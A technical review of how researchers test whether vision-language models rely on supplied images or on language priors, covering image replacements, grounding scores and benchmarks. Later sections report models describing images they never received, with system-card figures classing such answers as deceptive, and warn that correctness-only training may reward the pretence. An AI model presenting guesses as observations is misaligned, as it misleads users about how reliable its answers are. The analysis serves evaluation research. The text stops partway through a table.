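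Closely matched pairs also have a drawback, because they miss components that respond to both items in the same way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* points out that swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden reveals the components that respond differently to the two, but not those that respond to any political leader. Swapping a picture of a puppy for one of a goat likewise won't reveal components that respond to any animal. Noise disturbs those components too, so a researcher looking for them may have to use noise despite its other effects, or choose a less similar picture.

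### From a wrong photograph to the right one

A graded series of replacements can show which property of an image matters. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) built one in *Retrieved but Not Delivered*, a study of assistants that must remember photographs from long conversations. One user sends a picture of salmon on a board and later asks where the smaller piece sits. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answers "to the right of the main fillet" when it has the picture, but answers "on top of the main fillet" when it doesn't.

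They gave the model the messages needed for each of 173 questions and changed only the pixels. In one version they cut each photograph into 16 tiles and shuffled the tiles. In another they randomised the photograph's phase. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a position, and phase randomisation keeps the strengths but shifts the positions. They also restored the original mix of pixel values. The phase-randomised image has the colours and rough texture of the photograph, but no recognisable object.

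| What the model received | Accuracy gain over no image |
|---|---|
| Another question's photograph | 0.0 points |
| The right photograph with randomised phase | +3.5 |
| The right photograph with shuffled tiles | +8.1 |
| The right photograph | +15.0 |

The score was the same with the wrong photograph as with no photograph, since six questions improved and six got worse. So the mere presence of image tokens contributed nothing on these questions, unlike in SmolVLM's case. Shuffling the tiles preserved about half the gain from the right photograph, probably because many objects fit inside one tile. The paper treats the 11.6-point difference between the right photograph and its phase-randomised version as the value of the content.

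A phase-randomised image is a good replacement for questions about objects and positions, but not for the banana question, because a phase-randomised photograph of green bananas is still green. The 3.5-point gain could easily be chance, and it might come partly from questions about colour, where colour is legitimate evidence.

Two details limit how far the series generalises. First, the prompt allowed the model to answer "Insufficient information". In a related run, only 10 of the 31 answers that the photographs corrected had been confident mistakes, and the rest had been refusals. A model that has to guess might score higher without photographs, which would make the gain smaller. Second, the average conceals a large difference between types of question. The right photographs raised accuracy by 41 points over no photographs on the 61 questions that asked for a fact from a particular image,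 but by at most 3 points on the other three types.

### Six versions of a medical image

*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tests medical questions under six conditions: the real image, a uniform grey image, the real image with its patches shuffled, no image, a very similar image with a different recorded answer (a "hard negative"), and a corrupted image. The corrupted image has noise, blur, compression faults or 30% of its patches covered.

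They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text-trained and image-trained versions like those in their earlier *Beyond Accuracy*, and their own version, CORAL. They trained CORAL with rewards for answering correctly and for changing its answer when given a hard negative. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost on 400 questions under three of the replacements.

| Model | No image | Grey image | Shuffled patches |
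|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.0 | 13.0 | 12.8 |
| Trained on medical text | 9.3 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Trained on medical images | 4.0 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| CORAL | 12.5 | 12.3 | 16.5 |

Training on medical images nearly eliminated the model's reliance on them according to the first column, but made almost no difference according to the second. Zafar and colleagues stress the first reading and describe the image-trained model as not visually reliant. But the original model did worse with no image (34.5%) than with a grey one (43.5%), which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer when the image was missing. Training on text alone also raised accuracy without images by 12.5 points, while accuracy with real images stayed the same. Both kinds of training may simply have taught the models to pick an option even when there is no image.

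There is also some doubt about what one of the replacements was. For the original and image-trained models, the accuracy, the reliance score and the share of changed answers match those in the earlier *Beyond Accuracy* to within rounding. *Beyond Accuracy* describes the replacement as another question's image, but this paper describes it as the same image with shuffled patches. The two papers probably report the same runs, in which case one description is wrong. The difference matters because shuffling the patches keeps the colours and textures of the original scan, and substituting another patient's scan does not.

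The hard negatives have a more basic flaw. For each question, the method finds the most similar image with a different recorded answer, but that answer was recorded for the other image's own question. If the question is "Is the liver normal?" and the answer is "yes", the closest match might be another normal liver whose question was "Which organ is this?" The right answer to the first question would still be "yes", yet CORAL would earn a reward for changing it. Some training pairs have a similarity of 1.00, the maximum, and may be the same scan.

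This also weakens the paper's comparison between fields. Swapping in the most similar image lowered scores by at most 6.5 points on medical datasets and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. Zafar and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker grounding in medicine, but it could equally mean that similar scans often have the same answer.

### Editing one attribute

An edit can avoid these problems because the researcher decides exactly what changes. Visual CounterFact, a dataset of recoloured objects by Golovanevsky and colleagues, is a good example of the work involved, and both patching studies on recoloured objects used it.

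They began with objects that have a well-known colour. For 190 of these, at least 30% of people in an older psychology study had listed the colour as a typical feature, and GPT-4o suggested colours for the rest. They collected three photographs of each object on a white background, used GPT-4o to score them for the right object, the right colour, the background and realism, and dropped those that failed. To choose a false colour, they asked the model LLaVA-Next what colour the object usually is and picked at random from the five least likely of its common answers, avoiding similar colours such as red and orange. Finally, they outlined the object with a segmentation program and changed its hue while keeping its saturation and brightness settings.

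A second set of pictures changes the objects' sizes. A cherry 250 pixels wide might stand beside a squirrel 80 pixels wide, with both on a dashed line so that neither seems farther away. This set is harder to interpret, because a collage of a large cherry and a small squirrel doesn't clearly mean that the cherry is bigger in reality.

Changing only an object's hue can still change how it looks in other ways. Blue looks darker than yellow at the same brightness setting. Grey and black objects have almost no hue to change, so they needed hand-written rules. A blue strawberry may also look less like a strawberry, and a model that identifies it as a toy has no reason to expect it to be red. GPT-4o scored the photographs before the edit, so its scores don't reflect any of these problems.

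The models' answers are somewhat reassuring. When asked for the colour of "this" object, they were right 82–87% of the time on the ordinary pictures and nearly as often on the recoloured ones. In most of the remaining errors, they confused close shades such as gold and orange.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extended paired editing to five areas with PriVE-Bench, which has 722 original images and 1,469 edited ones. Image generators made many of the edits, such as removing a camel's hump or changing the number of a bird's wings. For the medical images, the researchers used two kinds of MRI scan of the same brain, which show the same tissue at different brightness. They cut the tumour out of one scan, pasted it into the same place in the other, and asked models whether the tumour region matched its surroundings. This method doesn't use an image generator, but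 the paste may leave an edge around the tumour that a model could notice without knowing anything about MRI.

PriVE-Bench classifies each answer as correct, following the prior, or other. GPT-5, no longer a leading model, answered 78.3% of questions about the original images correctly. On the edited images, it answered 46.7% correctly and followed the prior on 51.3%. Average counting accuracy across eight models fell from 83% on the originals to 17% on the edited images. The problem is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the prompts deliberately reminded the models of what is normally true.

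Sun and colleagues use the original images to check that the questions are answerable. This check is limited because a model can correctly report that a normal bird has two wings without using the picture, so success on the original doesn't show that it could have counted three wings in an edited version. On the MRI questions, the models averaged only 53% even on the original scans, which makes their errors on the edited ones hard to interpret.

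A better check is to enlarge the edited detail, which should help if a model failed only because the detail was too small. Adding a zoomed view raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points, so some of its apparent bias was probably a failure to resolve small details. Only one of the six open models improved with the better of its close-up views, by half a point.

### Checks on a replacement

Before reading a score as reliance on visual evidence, a tester should check the following:

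1. The right answer to the question that the model receives really does change, or becomes impossible to give. People should confirm this by answering that same question from the replacement, since an answer recorded for some other question proves nothing.
2. The relevant detail is visible at the resolution the model receives. De Curtò and colleagues wrote a simple program that estimated the distance to the car ahead from the pictures alone, with an average error of 9 centimetres. The models' failures therefore can't be due to missing information in the images.
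3. The editing itself has no effect. The tester can put the picture through the same software without changing the attribute, for instance by recolouring a red strawberry a slightly different red. If the answer moves, so would some of the measured effect.
4. Refusals and unreadable answers have their own column in the results, because a blank image can produce many more of them than a real one.
5. The change is larger than the variation between repeated runs on the identical image, measured with the same prompt and settings.
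6. The ranking of models survives a second replacement that is meant to remove the same thing. If a grey image and a missing image rank them differently, as they did for the medical models, the tester should report both rankings and find out what the models wrote when the image was missing.

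## Whether the scores predict unsupported claims

Even if a tester chooses the replacement image carefully, a low score may not mean that the original image fails to support the claim. To find out, researchers have to check the score against something else, and they have four main options.

| Check | What a good grounding score should do | What could mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled errors | Be lower for claims that people have marked as errors | The labels mark false claims, and an unsupported claim can be true |
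| Agreement | Rank answers much as a different kind of score does | Both scores may track something else, such as confidence |
| Rewording | Stay about the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't | A score can be stable and wrong |
| Planted reliance | Give the known answer for a model built to ignore the image, or to need it | Purpose-built models may be easier cases than ordinary ones |

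The problem with labels limits how well any score can do, because even a perfect measure of how much a claim depends on the photograph wouldn't reliably separate true claims from false ones. For example, a model might misread green bananas as brown, which is a false claim that depends heavily on the photograph, or call ripe bananas yellow out of habit, which is a true claim that doesn't depend on the photograph at all.

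### Fifty captioned photographs

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, tested the contrast score directly against labelled errors. Their method, SAFE, looks for words in a description that the picture doesn't support and makes the model less likely to use them. At each step it runs the model once normally and once with all the visual features set to zero. Each candidate word w then gets the score

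Δ(w) = log p(w | image, earlier words) − log p(w | zeros, earlier words).

The main test used captions of 50 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Zhao and colleagues identified hallucinated objects with CHAIR, a program that compares the objects in a caption with the objects that people had marked in the photograph. They then used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the score separated hallucinated objects from the other words. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated word has a lower score than a randomly chosen other word. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

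Zhao and colleagues compared SAFE's score, which reached 0.588, with two ordinary measures of uncertainty. Entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words, reached 0.380. Confidence, the probability of the most likely word, reached 0.401. The researchers conclude that uncertainty alone doesn't predict hallucination.

An AUROC well below 0.5 is also informative, so that conclusion is wrong. A measure that ranks 62% of pairs the wrong way round would rank 62% correctly if the tester reversed it. Reversed, entropy would score 0.620 and confidence 0.599, both higher than SAFE's score, so the contrast score was the least informative of the three on these 50 photographs. The tester would first have to learn the right direction from other labelled captions, and it might differ for another model.

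A larger run on 100 photographs produced 9,397 words, of which 115 were hallucinated objects. The hallucinated words had an average score of 0.185, against 0.211 for the rest, and the AUROC was 0.574. With only 115 errors, the AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.05 either way, so the score probably helps identify hallucinations, but not much. When Zhao and colleagues sorted words by score, 1.60% of the lowest tenth were hallucinated, compared with 0.43% of the second-highest tenth. If about 1.2% of all words are hallucinated, as in the larger run, rechecking the lowest tenth would find about 13% of the errors, compared with 10% for a random tenth.

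Averaging the score over a caption didn't help find captions with errors (AUROC 0.464). Zhao and colleagues point out that a single invented object makes the whole caption count as hallucinated, but its score has little effect when averaged with about 94 others.

They blame the modest results for single words on how rare hallucinations are. Rarity makes an AUROC less precise, but it doesn't push it towards 0.5, because the AUROC always compares one hallucinated word with one supported word. Missing labels could push it towards 0.5, since CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object and any error outside its list counts as a supported word. The comparison group is probably a bigger problem. It includes every "the" and "on", which get low scores because no photograph makes them much more likely. Comparing invented objects only with real ones would be fairer, and the score might well do better.

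### A falling score and a missing one

Zhao and colleagues also measured how the score changed over the course of captions for 30 photographs. For LLaVA-1.5, it averaged 0.39 in the first half of a caption and 0.07 in the second. For Shikra, another model with 7 billion parameters, it fell from 1.13 to 0.41. They take this as direct evidence that models rely less on the image and more on language priors as they write.

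The fall in the score isn't evidence for this, though it may be true. Both runs receive the same earlier words, which contain more and more of the information in the photograph, so the score would fall even for a model that checked every word against the photograph.

InstructBLIP is a more worrying case, because its score was close to zero throughout. A tester who had only the score would have concluded that the model ignores images, when it almost certainly uses them. It answered 89% of the questions correctly on the easiest setting of POPE, a yes/no test about objects where guessing gives 50%, and its captions mentioned 70% of the objects in the photographs. Zhao and colleagues explain the low score by saying that the fixed set of learned query vectors the model uses to summarise an image dominates how it combines image and text. A more likely explanation is that setting the features to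 zero didn't work as intended in this model.

### Correct answers are weak evidence

Labelled errors are expensive, so many researchers instead check whether their score is higher when the model answers correctly. Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, do this for a measure called Total Visual Integration. They run the model with and without the image and compare the internal vectors at the last position, layer by layer. The measure is the average distance between the two vectors from a chosen layer l* to the last layer L:

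TVI = [1 / (L − l* + 1)] × Σ d(z_with, z_without),

where the sum runs over the layers from l* to L, and d is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the vectors. Long and colleagues call l* the visual integration point. They picked it by hand for each model, at the layer where removing the image starts to have a larger effect on questions that need the image than on questions that don't. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B it came at around layers 18–20.

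On VLind-Bench, a test of language priors, the measure had a rank correlation of 0.72 with correctness for this model, compared with 0.15 for the same distance averaged over the earlier layers. Two rival measures did worse on the same questions. Average attention to the image correlated at 0.09, and the difference between the model's outputs with and without the image correlated at 0.30. The advantage over comparing outputs was much smaller for InternVL3-8B on ViLP, another test of language priors, where the figures were 0.571 and 0.562. Comparing outputs also doesn't require access to the model's internal states.

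Part of the evidence for the integration point is also circular. Long and colleagues classify a question as needing the image if removing the image changes the model's answer. The last vector determines the answer, so for those questions the vectors with and without the image have to move apart by the final layer. The layer where they begin to separate is a real finding, but the separation itself is nearly guaranteed, as is the correlation that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found with the output gap.

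The larger problem is that correctness and use of the image are different things. Suppose a model uses the image on exactly half of its questions, always reads it correctly, and otherwise answers from its prior. A perfect measure of image use would have these correlations with correctness:

- On conflict images, where the prior is always wrong, the correlation is 1, because the model is right exactly when it uses the image.
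- On ordinary images, where the prior is always right, there is no correlation to compute, because every answer is correct.
- On an equal mix of the two, the correlation is 0.58.

The measure is equally good in all three cases, so the correlation mostly reflects the choice of questions. VLind-Bench and ViLP favour a strong correlation because they deliberately use questions on which the prior misleads. The correlation is weaker on ordinary benchmarks. Lan and colleagues list three reasons why accuracy can remain high when the evidence is damaged: the image may contain the same information several times, a rough impression of it may be enough, or the wording of the question may suggest the answer. The model is guessing only in the last case.

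A measure that tracked only how easy a question is would correlate with correctness even if it contained no information about the image.

Long and colleagues ran one test without this weakness. When they applied a method that increases the model's attention to the image, the measure rose from 0.038 to 0.144, as a valid measure should. But accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 52.3%, so a nearly fourfold increase in the measure can come with only a small gain in accuracy.

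### Using the image to weight uncertainty

Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, use visual signals in almost the opposite way to SAFE. SAFE treats a low score as a warning. Hoche and colleagues treat it as a sign that the word is unimportant, like "the", and pay more attention to uncertainty about words that depend on the image. Their uncertainty score for an answer is

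U = Σ (α·S_out + β·S_att) × H,

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer and H is a token's entropy. S_out is the token's share of the total change in the model's predictions when the image is removed. S_att is its share of the total attention to the image. The weights α and β are fitted on training questions.

The score was tested on how well it predicts wrong answers from seven models on four sets of questions. Entropy alone had an average AUROC of 0.633. Weighting it by the change in predictions from the with-and-without comparison added almost nothing, giving 0.634. Weighting it by attention instead gave 0.656, and using both gave 0.662. A method that needs more compute, which samples several answers and checks whether they agree in meaning, reached 0.669.

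This approach misses the error that matters most here. When a model confidently writes "yellow" because of a language prior, the word has low entropy and the image has little effect on it, so it adds almost nothing to U. If "yellow" is a single token and the whole answer, its share is 100% and the weighting makes no difference.

The good results for attention seem to conflict with those of Long and colleagues, who found that it hardly correlated with correctness in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But Long and colleagues compare the total attention to the image across questions, while Hoche and colleagues compare tokens within one answer. Attention could be useful for comparing tokens but not for comparing questions. Hoche and colleagues also tested whether attention is highest on the parts of the image that matter. On radiology questions, a smaller Qwen model's average token probability predicted correctness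 with an AUROC of 0.687. Hiding a random tenth of the image tokens lowered this to 0.629, and hiding the tenth with the most attention lowered it to 0.569.

### When the video is the only source

Grounding scores have worked best in sign-language translation. This makes sense because the video contains the sentence the system has to translate, and there is no question to hint at an answer. A system that guesses will usually be wrong, so the unsupported translations and the incorrect translations are nearly the same ones.

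Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding or Guessing?*, compare each word's probability given the video with its probability given no video and given the wrong video. They use the higher of the last two, because a word that is likely in either case doesn't depend on this video. They also measure how much the model's internal vector and attention change, then train a formula on labelled hallucinations to combine these measures into a reliability score. A sentence's score is the average over the least reliable tenth of its tokens.

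They tested a gloss-based system, which learned from written labels for individual signs, and a gloss-free one, which learned without them. The table gives the AUROC for detecting translations that contain a hallucination. "Text-only" is the best score among confidence, perplexity and entropy.

| Language and system | Reliability | Text-only | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, gloss-based | 0.803 | 0.729 | 0.865 |
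| Chinese, gloss-free | 0.951 | 0.958 | 0.963 |
| German, gloss-based | 0.827 | 0.639 | 0.899 |
| German, gloss-free | 0.918 | 0.926 | 0.940 |

The reliability score did much better than text-only measures on the gloss-based systems and about as well on the gloss-free ones. Its inputs include the word's ordinary probability, which is the same as confidence, so it doesn't measure grounding alone. The fitted formula could also have learned patterns in the errors that are unrelated to the video. Still, combining the score with the text-only measures gave the best AUROC every time, so it seems to add information that those measures lack.

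The paper also reports up to 97% accuracy at detecting hallucinations, but always predicting an error would probably have been about as accurate. On the Chinese data, even the weakest measures had an average precision of about 0.98, which random guessing can reach only if nearly every translation contains an error.

Damaging the video is a better check, since a translator can't rely on signs it never received. When Hamidullah and colleagues added noise or dropped frames, reliability generally fell, although not at every step. They also forced each system to begin its German translation with "ab den" ("from the"). In one example, the gloss-free system produced a fluent forecast of rain and snow easing "from the afternoon hours", which was unrelated to the signing. The gloss-based system's sentence was ungrammatical but much closer to the correct translation.

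### Training for grounding

If a lack of grounding causes hallucinations, more grounding should reduce them. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* They use "grounding" to mean the ability to locate things, such as drawing a box around the object a phrase describes. They trained models based on three language models, with and without grounding tasks.

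Training the models to draw boxes around objects improved their boxes but did little to stop them from describing objects that weren't there. In one comparison, adding captions with boxes to the training of a Vicuna-based model raised the share of correctly placed boxes from 62% to 74%, but the share of objects in its captions that weren't in the photograph fell only from 12.9% to 12.6%. Compared with no box training at all, the largest drop in that second share on these photographs was from 14.5% to 12.5%, and it rose slightly in two of the four versions. One model described a woman who wasn't in the picture and drew a box for her.

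This is good evidence against assuming that a model with one kind of grounding also has the others. It doesn't show that dependence on the image is unrelated to hallucination, because a model can learn to draw boxes without using the image more when it writes. Geigle and colleagues also found that hallucination rates were about three to four times higher on a less familiar set of photographs than on COCO, which is in the training data of most of these models. SAFE's test used COCO, so there may have been unusually few errors to find.

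SAFE later tested something closer to dependence by penalising words with low contrast scores. The results are mixed. On MMHal-Bench, the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers with hallucinations fell from 76% to 44%, but the benchmark has only 96 questions and one AI judge. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 56% to 53% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 63% to 60% for Shikra, but rose from 42% to 47% for InstructBLIP. SAFE also makes captions shorter, which leaves less room for errors.

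Zhao and colleagues argue that the score is valid because it helps reduce hallucinations. They also defend setting the features to zero partly because this scored 3.55 on MMHal-Bench, compared with 3.48 for a learned "no image" vector and 3.15 for noise. This is a sensible way to choose a method for reducing hallucinations but not a good way to choose a measurement, because a penalty can help for reasons unrelated to what the score is supposed to measure.

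### Agreement and rewording

Few studies compare different measures on the same answers. Long et al. compare three, while Zhao et al., Hoche et al. and Hamidullah et al. mainly compare their own scores with text-only uncertainty. None of the four papers evaluates contrast scores, Shapley values and patching on the same set of labelled errors, so nobody knows whether these methods would flag the same claims.

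Comparisons across whole models are easier but less informative. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between two of its measures over eight models. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.96. Better models may also score higher on everything, which would produce a correlation even if only one measure were related to grounding. The paper also finds that accuracy was 6 to 14 points above the grounding score in every model and concludes that the models answer partly without grounding. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them has no clear meaning.

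The ideal test of whether a score survives rewording asks the same question in several ways and checks that the score stays the same. The four versions of each question in Singla and colleagues' benchmark are new questions, although they describe the benchmark as controlling the phrasing. An AI rater gave the versions average similarity scores of only 1.3 to 3.2 out of 5 compared with the original and judged all of them harder, so a change in a model's score between versions could be appropriate. There is little evidence from true rewording, and it is not encouraging. In the driving test by de Curtò and colleagues, SmolVLM's apparent dependence on the image varied with the prompt. Repeating a measurement on new data isn't enough either, since Kadir and Sonntag's rankings of attention heads held up on new data but still depended on how the researchers measured attention.

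### Models with a known answer

Nobody knows how much an ordinary model's answer depended on the image. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model whose dependence on the image they control, but few have.

Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, paired pictures of coloured handwritten digits with text records that contained an unrelated number. They trained one classifier to report the digit from the image, one to report the number from the text, and one to report both. Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution, searches for small edits to the image and text that change the classifier's answer. It then combines edited and original inputs to get four scores, and uses these to calculate an image effect, a text effect and an interaction, as in the banana example. For the first two classifiers, which each need only one input, both this method and an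 older one, InterSHAP, identified the right input in every case.

This is a useful but easy minimum standard, since swapping the image would also reveal that the text-only classifier ignores it. In a harder test, Hasić and colleagues trained a classifier to label chest X-ray studies as normal or abnormal, and in 6% of the studies they planted a shortcut, a hospital marker in the image that gave away the abnormal label. Their method flags predictions with an unusual pattern of reliance, and it separated the shortcut cases perfectly (AUROC 1.000). They warn that a common shortcut could escape detection because reliance on it would not look unusual.

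*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) applies a similar approach to models that receive only images. It describes a set of vision models deliberately built to rely on particular visual attributes, and an AI agent that tries to identify those attributes. Because the models receive no text, the test can't show whether a method separates visual evidence from a language prior.

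For ordinary models, a tester can at least include placebo edits, which are changes that shouldn't affect the answer. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measures reliance on the surrounding scene by erasing an object, such as the fork in a kitchen, and asking whether it is there. It then asks about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture and subtracts the error rate on this second question from the error rate on the first. This removes any general tendency to answer "yes" and much of the effect of the editing. In two models, placebo edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. That error is small enough for a tester to detect strong reliance, but it could hide weak reliance or be mistaken for it.

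None of these tests covers partial reliance in a model that writes free text. A researcher could train a vision-language model to follow the image on 30% of questions and its prior on the rest, then confirm the proportion with images that conflict with the prior. An accurate score should then be about 30%, including on questions where the image and the prior agree.

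## Whether dependence on evidence amounts to honesty

Even a score that perfectly measured a model's dependence on the image would not measure whether the model describes that dependence accurately. A model that writes "the scan shows no fracture" claims both that the bone is not fractured and that it learned this from the scan, and either claim can be true when the other is false.

### A true answer with a false basis

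The table shows how an answer can be true, depend on the image or accurately state its basis without meeting all three conditions. Each answer is listed with a history that the user can't see.

| What the model writes | What happened | True? | Depends on the image? | Stated basis accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The scan shows no fracture." | It guessed, and the bone is intact | Yes | No | No |
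| "In this drawing, the upper line is longer." | The lines are equal, but the arrowheads at their ends misled it | No | Yes | Yes |
| "I have no scan. Most are normal, so I'd guess no fracture." | It guessed, and the bone is intact | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The cloudy patch in the left lung indicates pneumonia." | The patient has pneumonia, but the model used a hospital marker in the corner of the image | Yes | Yes | No |

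The first and third answers come from the same guess, so neither a test of accuracy nor a test of dependence on the image can distinguish them. The fourth answer would pass both tests even though its explanation is wrong.

Calling a model's error an illusion requires care, because models have probably read about the famous illusions. A model that answers "the lines are equal" may be repeating a textbook, and would be wrong if someone had redrawn the lines with different lengths. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed classic illusions in controlled ways and found several reasons why models' answers stay the same. In GPT-5, memory overrode the picture. In Claude Opus 4.1, memory and perception competed, and Qwen models seemed to have trouble processing the picture at all. An error belongs in the second row only if it comes from the drawing itself.

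### Is it dishonest to answer from the prior?

Answering from language priors is arguably dishonest because users reasonably assume that the answer rests on the evidence they supplied. Someone who attaches a scan and asks about it will take a plain "no fracture" as a reading of that scan, whether or not the model writes "the scan shows". If the model only guessed, the user gets a false impression of how reliable the answer is.

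An answer of "no fracture" can be much stronger evidence when it depends on the scan. Suppose 5% of scans show a fracture, and a careful reader detects 90% of fractures and correctly clears 90% of intact bones. When this reader reports no fracture, the chance of one falls to about 0.6%. A model that ignores the scan and always answers "no fracture" leaves the chance at 5%. Its answer will usually be true, but a patient who believes the model read the scan carefully faces nearly nine times the risk they think they do.

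The opposing argument is that priors are part of reading well, so relying on them need not be dishonest. Suppose a blurred photograph shows some bananas, and bananas in such photographs are yellow nine times as often as green. The blurred colours are three times as likely if the bananas are green as if they are yellow. Multiplying the odds gives 9:3, so the bananas are still yellow with a probability of 75%. A reader who ignored the prior would answer "green" and be wrong three times out of four. The best answer is "yellow", which the prior already favoured, but its contrast score is negative because the photograph lowered its probability from 90% to 75%.

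Whether it is dishonest for a model to answer from language priors depends partly on what the user asked for. A student who guesses on a multiple-choice exam isn't lying, because everyone expects guesses on such exams. Lying also usually requires some awareness that what one says is false, and researchers haven't established that models have this awareness for most of these answers.

The second argument is right about the use of priors, and the first is right about how a model presents the result. An answer such as "Probably yellow, though the photo is too blurred to be sure" uses the prior without misleading anyone. Presenting a guess as an observation can be dishonest, and the hard cases are when the model writes only "yellow" and the user has to infer what the answer is based on. This is harmless in a quiz but not in a hospital, where staff will act on the answer as a reading of the scan.

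### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Removing the image altogether makes false claims about it much easier to identify, because any description must be invented. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage if the model gives it without expressing uncertainty or acknowledging any assumptions. They distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an input it was given. A mirage can lead to a correct answer, as in the first row of the table.

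Phantom-0 has 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, such as what type of fracture is visible in an X-ray. The average mirage rate was over 60% when the questions came without added instructions. Adding instructions of the kind common in evaluations raised most models' rates to 90–100%. Such instructions presumably imply that everything is in order and that an answer is expected, so a tester's prompt may produce some of the behaviour the test measures.

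Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, without supplying any images. "Normal" was a common answer, but the model diagnosed disease much more often, including heart attacks and melanoma that would need urgent treatment. A model's prior therefore needn't match how common a condition is among patients. If an upload fails unnoticed, the result could be a false alarm as easily as false reassurance.

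To show how convincing a text-only system can be, they then trained a language model with 3 billion parameters, which can't process images, on about 573,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it outscored every leading multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

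This result seriously undermines the benchmark but reveals little about the models that scored lower, since the top-scoring system had been trained on that benchmark's own questions. It also shows how a claim can have a false basis without any obvious dishonesty. The system never had an X-ray, so every finding it described was invented. But it had learned to produce this kind of explanation after this kind of question, and its training had never required it to distinguish between a present X-ray and a missing one.

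In the third experiment, Asadi and colleagues tested only GPT-5.1. They asked it questions from three benchmarks without the images, first without mentioning that the image was missing, and then with a note saying so and an instruction to guess. The model was less accurate on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in 5 and the same in 2. The researchers infer that the model has two modes, a cautious one when told to guess and another in which it exploits hidden patterns in the questions while describing an imaginary picture.

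Models may have two modes, but an instruction to guess might instead make them reason less carefully. Under either explanation, if a model scores higher when it writes as though it had the image, training that rewards only correct answers can also reward the pretence. The effect also matters for tests in earlier sections, because Ma and colleagues told models to guess if they saw no image, which may have made the models' priors look weaker than they are in ordinary use.

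### Answering from text or from an imaginary picture

A model that describes a missing scan might pick an answer from the wording of the prompt and add "the scan shows" because answers usually contain such phrases. Or it might form something like a false image internally and describe that. The difference matters for honesty because the second would be closer to a sincere mistake.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in the internal vectors of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. They used another model to rephrase each question four times and ran every version with and without its image. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, and "non-mirage-like" if it objected to the missing image. When two phrasings of one question got different labels, they made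 a good pair for training a simple classifier, because they shared an image and had nearly the same wording.

The classifiers used only the vectors from the run *with* the image. On VQA-RAD, the radiology questions, they identified the label from the main set of vectors 72–75% of the time. A classifier that used only the words of the response was right 59–62% of the time. The classifiers were less accurate on two other benchmarks, at 57–68%.

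The label "mirage-like" can apply even when a model used the image. A model gets the label if it reads a normal scan correctly but would also have guessed "normal" without it, which is the agreement problem again. The classifiers may therefore detect whether a phrasing would have prompted the model to object to a missing image, rather than whether the model used the image it had. Another version of the test subtracted the vectors of the no-image run from those of the run with the image, and reached 96–97% on the same questions. Nearly all of that result followed from how the classes were defined, because the two responses were similar by definition in one class and the no-image response was an objection in the other.

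The case for two mechanisms rests mainly on the differences between benchmarks. An AI rater judged that 98% of the mirage-like cases in VQA-RAD were questions that a person couldn't answer without the image, compared with 58% and 50% in the other two sets. Ben-Levi and colleagues also measured how much the question's text helps the smaller model, using

log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?").

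The average was +1.20 on MMMU-Pro and +0.30 on MedXpertQA, a set of medical exam questions, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. They conclude that when the wording helps little, the model constructs a false picture instead.

A misleading prior would also explain these numbers, because the formula covers only the correct answer and comes out negative when the wording strongly suggests a wrong one. A model that habitually answers "no" to radiology questions could produce negative values without imagining a scan. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their two mechanisms as a hypothesis and their evidence as correlational.

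In the 200 runs of Gemini 3 Pro, the question was identical and only the random choice of words differed, yet the diagnoses ranged from healthy to urgent. This suggests that the model probably had not settled on a particular scan before it began to write, and filled in the details along the way. It could still have had a vaguer false image, or formed one partway through the answer.

### Missing images as a test of deception

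OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines a deceptive response as one that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. To test for deception, OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. It classified 87% of the responses from its earlier model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% of those from GPT-5 Thinking.

Training explains much of the improvement. OpenAI had given GPT-5 tasks that it couldn't complete, including questions with important content removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't. The 9% result shows that the training worked on a case much like the training tasks, but it is weaker evidence that the model had become more candid in general.

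The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the next two versions.

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
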